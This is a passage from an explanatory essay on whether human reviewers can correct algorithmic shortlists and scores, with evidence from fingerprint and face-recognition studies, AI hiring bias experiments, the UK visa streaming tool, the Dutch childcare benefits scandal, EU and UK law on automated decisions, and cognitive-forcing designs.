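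Political scientists call this power agenda-setting, meaning control over which options come up for a decision. It also affects the choice among the options that remain, because a recruiter given one strong candidate and four weak ones has practically no decision left to make. The recruiter has evidence about the five people on the list and can depart from any suggested order, but has no evidence about the other candidates and can't choose them.

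A shortlist can still lead to better choices, because comparing five people is easier than comparing 200. For the best applicant to get the job, two things have to go right:

chance of hiring the best applicant = chance that the list includes them × chance that the recruiter then picks them.

In an invented example, a list of five includes the best applicant 60% of the time, and the recruiter picks that person 70% of the time when they are listed, so the best applicant is chosen 42% of the time. A list of 20 includes the best applicant 90% of the time, but if the recruiter then picks correctly only 40% of the time, the overall chance falls to 36%. The shorter list does better here even though it leaves out the best applicant more often.

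### Holding people to the list

If software can leave out the right answer, letting people look beyond its list seems sensible. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people recruited online, who sorted photographs into 16 categories of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. For each picture, software narrowed the 16 labels to a smaller set. People had to choose from that set in the strict version, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and choose any remaining label.

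The designer decides how often the set may omit the right label. If the limit is 5%, the designer tunes the software on pictures with known labels until its sets contain the right one about 95% of the time. People who must choose from those sets can therefore be right at most about 95% of the time. They still did better under this strict version than when they could choose a label outside the set, at every competitive setting. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that when people could leave the set, they gave fewer right answers when it omitted the right label than wrong answers when it contained that label.

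The software was also more accurate, with its best guess right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76% for people working alone. Both saw the same picture. Like the loan specialists, people therefore had little extra information to justify choosing an answer outside the shortlist.

An employer, however, can't measure how often its software leaves out the best applicant, because it seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Which applicant is best also depends partly on what the employer values, whereas the label of a photograph is a matter of fact.

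### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Police forces have used computer-generated shortlists for decades. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with a database of prints and returns the most similar ones, usually ranked and scored. A human examiner then decides whether any match.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of a candidate list affects fingerprint examiners' decisions. They sent 160 marks to each of 23 qualified examiners as part of their normal casework, without telling them about the study. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The researchers placed the true match at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of about half.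 Examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate.

The true match's position on the list had no clear effect on how often examiners missed it overall. They missed it 26% of the time both when it was first and when it was last, and slightly more often when it was in between. But they spent longer on it when it was first, and quick comparisons produced more errors. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss the match if it was lower on the list. Position therefore seems to matter mainly when examiners hurry, although the study did not vary how much time they had.

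Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate on the list. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which may have been a misclick. The other 12 were also mostly of candidates near the top.

The clustering of false identifications near the top of the list doesn't prove that the order misled anyone, because AFIS puts the most similar prints first and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the errors occurred on lists with the true match further down. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since an examiner could mistake a very similar print for a match wherever the true one is. The researchers' second experiment provides better evidence, because they shuffled some lists and false identifications still clustered near the top.

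The scores had less influence than the order. Exaggerating the differences between scores had no overall effect on misses in the second experiment or in a third. But examiners may still have used the scores to some extent, because in the second experiment they missed fewer true matches that had high scores.

### Would shuffling the list help?

One remedy is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would receive the same prints without the software's scores or ranking, so a coarser output might protect judgment here. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, report that the Dutch national police were considering this. They warn that if 95% of matches appear in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them.

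That same figure gives an estimate of the extra work shuffling would create. Suppose a list of 20 contains the true match, which is first 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from second to twentieth. An examiner working down the list would reach it after an average of 1.5 comparisons, or 10.5 if the list were shuffled. Shuffling adds this work only where examiners may stop once they find a match, as some jurisdictions allow. The examiners in the experiment had to finish every list.

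Shuffling could also make examiners miss more true matches. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, the odds of missing the true match were about one and a half times as high on shuffled lists, but the third experiment showed no such difference. In both experiments, the examiners had no reason to think that anyone had changed the order, so they probably assumed the shuffled lists were ranked. If they were told a list was unordered, they might treat every candidate alike. Nobody tested that, and the researchers thought it was too early to recommend any change in practice.

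The Dutch police already give examiners some control over what is on the list, which shuffling can't do. If the first search produces no match, an examiner changes which features of the mark the software uses and searches again, and a third examiner can then do the same. A recruiter who could change the search criteria and request another five applicants would have similar control.

### Choosing among lookalikes

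Searching a huge database also makes the examiner's task harder. Suppose one unrelated fingerprint in ten million (an invented figure) closely resembles a particular mark. A database of 30,000 prints, about the size of the one in the experiment, probably contains no such lookalike, but a database of 300 million contains about 30, and the software is designed to find them. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a print from the Madrid train bombings. According to Gibb and Riemen, a review attributed the error partly to confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the prints.

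Face recognition creates the same difficulty. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from software that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. Each list showed the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They randomised the order, so rank can't explain the errors. In the second experiment, participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't on the list.

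| Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, but they scored no better than 50%. Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud. Officers with more years in the job were no more accurate.

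The specialists did better because they picked the wrong face less often, but they missed as many true matches as everyone else. Their training may have helped, or people with a talent for faces may have ended up in the job. A group of seven is too small to give a precise estimate.

True matches are much rarer outside the laboratory. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At 60 lists a day, an officer would encounter a fraud about once every seven working days, even if the software always put the earlier photograph on the list. This rarity may also cause officers to miss a larger share of frauds at work than they did in the test.

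The software in this study is very dated, but better software doesn't necessarily make the human check more useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that face recognition is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them. A better search can also find more convincing lookalikes when the right person isn't in the database.

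### Scores and criminal records beside a face

Face-recognition systems often display a confidence score beside each candidate, and sometimes personal details. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

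Participants rated the man with the highest score as most similar to the robber, giving him an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.58 for the man with the middle score and 3.20 for the man with the lowest. Yet the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each man. The larger problem was that 74% of participants picked anyone at all.

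In a second task, the screen showed a random piece of personal history instead of a score. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes and 23% chose the one who had served in the coast guard. The remaining 26% chose a man who had supposedly been in prison during the robbery. Many of them had probably not read carefully, since most participants did badly on a test of what they had seen.

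Personal history therefore seemed to influence identifications more than scores did. But the comparison is imperfect because all the faces in the first task were White and all those in the second were Black. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding both kinds of information and randomising the order, or revealing the scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

Replacing a score with a verdict may be worse than hiding the score. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the software's similarity score or only its yes/no decision, but with only the decision they were more inclined to say that the faces matched and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

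### From investigative lead to arrest

Police departments often label a face-recognition match an investigative lead, to make clear that it doesn't identify anyone. Despite such a label, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. State police had matched a face from the shop's surveillance video to Williams's driving-licence photo, and reported the match as an investigative lead only and not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photos, including one of Williams, to a security consultant who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and the consultant picked Williams.

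The consultant's choice added little to the software's match, because both selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. The detectives in effect counted the same evidence twice, much as the judge may have done in the Loomis case. Evidence unrelated to Williams's appearance, such as his whereabouts on the day, would have tested the match independently.

Telling people not to rely on a match may also have little effect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an earlier experiment in which made-up verdicts from face-recognition software influenced people's decisions even though the researchers had asked them to disregard the verdicts. Many police users are poorly prepared to resist that influence. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 government report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

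A traditional line-up has a safeguard that face-recognition candidate lists lack. Police surround the suspect with people they know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake. Everyone on a face-recognition list is a possible suspect, so a reviewer's mistake doesn't show. Stewart and Kukucka therefore propose adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. If half the faces on each list were of this kind and reviewers picked one of them in 5% of searches, they would probably pick innocent people from the other half at least as often. This would let police estimate an error rate that is otherwise hidden.

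### Biased recommendations in hiring

Employers often rely on a person to catch screening software's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. The article reports on an experiment from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) that tested whether reviewers correct an AI that favours candidates of one race.

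The researchers recruited 528 Americans online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions across 16 occupations. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. In every remaining decision, participants therefore favoured one group by choosing two of its members and one from the other.

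The table shows the estimated share of decisions that favoured the White candidates.

| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only the White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| White candidates about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
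| Only the non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate biases almost exactly and resisted the extreme ones only slightly. Those who called the recommendations poor still followed them to a considerable extent. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people's choices less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

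People are probably less willing to follow an AI against good evidence than the experiment suggests. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. They might have objected if the AI had passed over someone clearly better. But employers often choose between similar applicants, and if they all break ties with the same biased software, one group will lose again and again without any single decision looking unreasonable.

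These participants could also see all five candidates, including those the AI had not recommended, whom a real shortlist would have removed. The moderate bias in the experiment came from shortlists that Wilson and colleagues made by having three language models rank résumés for each job and keeping the top tenth. When White candidates were compared with one other group at a time for high-status jobs, they took an average of about 74% of the places.

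Suppose an employer's software fills a shortlist of five in the same way, from equal numbers of equally qualified White and Black applicants. If each place independently has a 74% chance of going to a White applicant, about 22% of the lists will be entirely White (0.74⁵). Even a fair-minded recruiter could not choose a Black applicant from those lists. Unbiased software would also produce an all-White list about 3% of the time, so a recruiter who saw only one such list could not tell whether the software was biased. To find out, the employer would have to compare many lists with the full pools of applicants, which is close to what New York City's hiring law requires.

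## Who is responsible when the machine only gave a score?

When people complain about an automated rating, the institution often replies that an official made the decision. The UK Home Office gave this answer in 2020 about a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green. In a statement reproduced by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, the department said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

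### Red, amber and green visa applications

The Home Office began rolling out its "streaming tool" in 2015. The tool used a series of yes/no questions to rate the risk each application posed. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), nationality was one of the factors, and applicants whose nationality was on a list of suspect nationalities automatically received a red rating.

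In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined how officers used the ratings. The table shows visit-visa applications in Croydon in January and February 2017, with the number of decisions managers expected each officer to make per day.

| Rating | Applications | Approved | Expected decisions per day |
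|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 25 |

Officers approved almost half of the red applications, so they didn't treat the colour as an order to refuse. Among people applying to settle in the UK, they approved 72% of red applications and 63% of amber ones. Red visit visa applications may have been weaker than green ones, so the gap in their approval rates doesn't prove that the rating influenced officers. To measure its influence, someone would have had to compare near-identical applications with different colours, as researchers did with Wikipedia edits on either side of a threshold.

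The colour determined how much attention an application received, since an officer working at the expected pace could spend three times as long on a red application as on a green one. It also determined which decisions a manager checked. Managers had to review a refused green application or an approved red one, but not a decision that matched the rating, so an officer who refused a red application avoided review. In those two months Croydon's officers made more than 3,600 decisions that went against the colour. The office had five managers to review them, which works out to about 18 decisions per manager per working day.

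Staff told the inspectors that the rating was only a guide. But when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. Bolt warned that the tool risked becoming a "de facto decision-making tool". Foxglove, the legal organisation that later challenged the tool, said the inspection had found that this had already happened, which goes further than Bolt's warning.

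Foxglove also objected to a feedback loop. A nationality could join the suspect list if it was associated with many "adverse events", and refused visas counted as adverse events. If officers scrutinised one nationality more closely and refused 30% of its applicants, but refused only 10% of equally qualified applicants of another nationality, the extra refusals would help keep the first nationality on the list. Each officer may have judged each case honestly, and none could have seen the loop from a single file.

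The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on it, and denied that it was discriminatory. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) quotes the department as saying it had already been reviewing how the tool operated. In the Home Office's parliamentary answer *Visas* (2024), a minister said that neither the tool nor its replacement used AI. That makes little difference here, since a fixed set of questions can direct officers' attention as effectively as machine learning can.

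The replacement sorts visa applications by complexity. *An inspection of visit visa operations*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that officers were generally deciding cases on their merits and weighing the evidence soundly, but that the Home Office did not routinely check whether the sorting worked.

### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority gave its officials even less information. It administers childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received, according to a report by the national data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. The model used several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

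Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who received no information about why the score was high. The official could search the file for mistakes, but could not tell whether the score reflected a doubtful invoice or a foreign passport.

The authority also suspended payments to the families the model selected, so they lost money before an official opened their file. The official could then label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. If a parent with this label had to repay more than €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent pay in instalments.

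The model caused only part of the harm, as Amnesty International acknowledges. The rules were so harsh that a family could lose all its benefits over a missing signature, and the authority was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

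Having an official review their applications took a legal right away from the families under suspicion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only when it is fully automated. Amnesty International points out that families with low scores had this right because a computer had approved their applications, while families with high scores did not because an official had reviewed theirs.

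### Liability, blame and control

Responsibility can mean at least three things. Legal liability falls on whoever must answer to a court or regulator and put the harm right. Blame falls on whoever people think is at fault. Control belongs to whoever could have changed the outcome.

In the Dutch case, the tax authority controlled the model, the suspensions and the repayment rules, but parents took the blame for years, until a parliamentary inquiry led the cabinet to resign in January 2021. The reviewing officials controlled the fraud label but not the score or the suspension. When an institution says that "officials decided", it describes their formal authority, but those officials may have had only a small part of the control.

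### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

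The GDPR restricts decisions that meet three conditions. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court found that SCHUFA's scoring could meet all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

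Producing a score is itself an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. People must also be able to contest the result and have a human intervene.

The court's main reason was that people would lack protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. Loomis made much the same objection to his COMPAS scores in Wisconsin. In a later case, decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

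The third condition makes a scoring company's duties depend on its customers' behaviour. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was far from obvious that a score is a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders act. If banks approved a third of low-scoring applicants after making their own enquiries, the same score might not count as a decision. The Dutch benefit model seems clearly to meet the condition, at least where a high score stopped a family's payments. The British visa ratings are harder to classify, because officers approved half of the applications rated red.

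"Draws strongly" also tests how closely decisions follow the score, which is an imperfect guide to how much the score influenced them. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because it relies on the score, or because its staff have read about the same debts in the same file and reached the same view.

Dutch regulators are still working out what this means for government. In October 2024, the data protection regulator advised that selecting someone for a check is not always an automated decision, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, an inquiry into government risk-selection tools. In an August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the same regulator urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its selection tools against the GDPR. The regulator was concerned that meaningful human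 intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did.

In May 2026, a Dutch state commission called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026).

### Loomis and the written warning

In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges could use COMPAS scores and required a written warning in every presentence report that contained one. The warning had to state that the developer kept its method secret, that the scores were based on data about groups, that nobody had yet validated them on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether they overstated the risk posed by minority offenders.

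A judge warned that scores may be too high for some defendants knows to be careful, but not whether this defendant's 8 should be a 7 or a 4. The judge could ignore the score, follow it anyway or lower it by guesswork, and any of these would comply with the ruling.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that the court was wrong to rely on human discretion at all. The chapter proposes a statistical test for predictions about matters other than a person's own future conduct, such as whether two DNA samples match. If the tool makes fewer errors than people and distributes them fairly, people should use its prediction without adjusting it. If it does worse, they should not use it. In either case, the chapter considers it a mistake to ask each official to correct the tool case by case.

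This argument is persuasive when the tool and the person have the same evidence, as in the loan experiment. But it overlooks information that the person has and the tool lacks. A tool can be more accurate than people on average and still be wrong in cases that a person can recognise. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, discounted scores that a technical fault had corrupted.

The chapter's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a prediction about what someone will do can justify a burden such as prison only if it rests on that person's own past actions, and only if the person had a fair chance to know the consequences. COMPAS's assessments draw on facts such as family background and choice of friends. If these facts should not count towards a prison sentence, a judge who only reduces the score's weight is still counting them, so the chapter concludes that the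 score should get no weight. It applies the same standard to judges themselves, who in Wisconsin may consider a defendant's education even without software.

### Who answers for the supplier's score?

Software companies often supply a score and leave its use to the customer, which can limit their control. *Supervising Automated Decisions* gives the example of the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire published in 2005. Lynn Webster wrote it to help doctors identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors use a high score to refuse or withdraw pain medication. One item adds points for childhood sexual abuse, but only if the patient is a woman.

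An American lawsuit concerns the opposite case, a supplier that may have more control than it admits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither order decided whether Workday had discriminated.

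If the agency theory succeeds, both the supplier and the employer could be liable for the same rejection. This seems sensible where each controls part of the outcome. An employer can change its criteria or stop using the software, but only the supplier can examine how the software ranks applicants across thousands of employers.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates employers that use software's "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. These employers must notify candidates and publish the results of an independent bias audit no more than a year old.

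The audit's central figure is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If software advances 30 of 100 White applicants and 18 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6. The law requires employers to publish this number but sets no minimum. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. The law applies if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a software score at 40% and an interview and a work sample at 30% each needs an audit. If it lowers the score to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, it may not need one, even though the score can still decide between two candidates who did equally well on the rest. People may also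 give a score more influence than its official weight, as participants did when they reproduced an AI's racial preferences in the hiring experiment.

Employers decide for themselves whether this test covers them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law, used no such software or decided that a person had enough discretion to put them outside the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

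### The EU and UK tests for human involvement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers coarse outputs more broadly. It classes many systems as high-risk if organisations use them for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing or migration. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment.

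Article 6(3) always treats one of these listed systems as high-risk if it profiles people, so such a system cannot use this exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate matters such as people's reliability, health or performance at work. For example, software that sorts benefit applications by the applicant's risk of fraud would be high-risk even if it only produced a flag that the official was free to ignore, whereas software that sorts them by language could be exempt.

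Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by police, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

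These requirements fit the second condition of meaningful judgment, that reviewers can depart from the output, better than the third, that they should do so mainly when it is wrong. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own, since teaching Skitka's students about it did not reduce their omission errors. The two-person rule is more concrete, but the second check adds little if both reviewers see the same high-ranked face and expect a match.

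Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Until those duties apply, the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment are the main EU-wide limits on such scores.

The Act would also help people in the position of the Dutch parents, who were not given an explanation. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This applies even when a person made the decision based on the system's output, so an institution could no longer avoid explaining a score by adding a reviewer.

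Britain has kept the older approach, in which people's rights depend on whether a human took part in the decision, but has added a legal test for human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

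The Act also relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions. The main exception is decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that make significant automated decisions must tell the people affected, let them put their case, and allow them to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These particular safeguards do not apply when a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so organisations still have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role.

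The Home Office already describes another tool, IPIC, in such terms. In a case before the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, it said that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptance. Staff must also enter an accepted recommendation in a separate system before anything happens. These are safeguards against pressure to conform, but we can't tell from them whether staff reject the right recommendations, and staff can do the extra data entry without thinking about the case.

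### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that a human operator can instead protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was leaking coolant, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators reasonably took the light to mean the valve was shut. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had chosen what the light would show. A risk score based on rearrest can similarly mislead a judge who takes it for a measure of reoffending.

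A coarse output makes this kind of blame more likely because the record of the decision contains a person's signature and very little about the machine. A reviewer who approves a false flag can't cite a faulty explanation from the machine, because it didn't provide one.

But the nearest person does not always get the blame. No single reviewing official became publicly identified with the Dutch scandal, and the visa challenge was brought against the Home Office, not its officers. Following official advice can also protect a person from blame, which is how Albright explained the leniency of Kentucky's judges. Elish's account probably fits best when an accident has a few identifiable operators. In a large bureaucracy, the greater danger may be that nobody takes responsibility, because the designer blames the official, who blames the score.

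### When oversight rules protect the tool

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticizes the laws that govern institutions rather than the institutions themselves. Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that the policies largely depended on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly cannot.

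If that assumption is false, an oversight rule can do harm. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed tool decide alone may adopt it once a person has to approve the result. The rule then makes the tool look legitimate and shields the people who chose and built it from scrutiny. The Loomis ruling fits this description fairly well. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but permitted its use because judges would exercise discretion.

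Green's claim about human ability is somewhat too strong. Some child-welfare staff and a minority of bail judges have departed from tools in useful ways, and the commissioner in Dane County may well have done better than the recommendations. But these successes varied with the person, the tool and the evidence available, so a legislature can't assume them. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both before the agency could proceed.

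Green's proposal would change who bears the burden of proof. Under most current rules, an injured person must show that an official's involvement was a formality, usually without access to the records. Under the proposal, the Home Office would have had to test, before introducing its colour ratings, whether visa officers could recognise a wrong rating at the pace it expected of them.

### Why a named decision-maker still matters

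Removing the official would still be unsafe. A person who has lost a benefit or a visa needs someone with the authority to hear new facts and reverse the decision, and a court needs someone whose reasons it can examine. If the institution's only answer were that the software produced a score, an appeal might establish just that the score was calculated correctly.

Courts can also enforce a promise of individual judgment. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government claimed that immigration supervisors still decided each case, so the judge could check the detention figures against that claim. If the law had openly allowed the tool to decide, the detainees would have lost the argument that they were denied individual decisions.

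The need for redress is a better reason to have a person hear appeals than to have one make the first decision. An agency could approve straightforward applications automatically and use the time saved to give refused applicants a careful hearing. Someone who appeals brings information the system lacked and gives the official a specific claim to investigate, while an official who receives a high score at the first decision has neither.

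People need more than the name of a responsible official to get redress. That official must know why the system selected their case, have the power to undo the consequences and have enough time to review it. Dutch parents could contact the tax authority and send it documents, but when they asked which information was wrong or missing, officials often did not answer. The authority's reviewers did not know why the model had selected a family, so they could not have explained the selection to the parents.

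## What helps people judge for themselves, and how can it be tested?

An official who has to answer for a decision needs their own view of the case, and shortening the AI's output doesn't give them one. Designers can protect people's judgment more directly by making them decide before they see the output, collecting human and AI judgments separately, showing evidence instead of a verdict, or giving no advice when advice does harm.

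### Deciding before seeing the output

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors think again before they settle on a diagnosis. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it with AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

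| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, although people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing makes people rely less on correct predictions.

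Participants who had to decide first did not do significantly better than those who had to wait or click, so a pause may work as well as deciding first. Deciding first has the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that were best at stopping them from following wrong advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also increase mental load and lower performance. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

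Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In its two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better.

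The tasks may explain the difference. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A prediction of violence is harder to check than a proposed path through a network, and making people think longer about it achieves little if they have no further evidence to consider.

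### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer must still choose between the two answers when they differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose removing that choice. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

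Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If all three judgments are independent, the chance that the final answer is right is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

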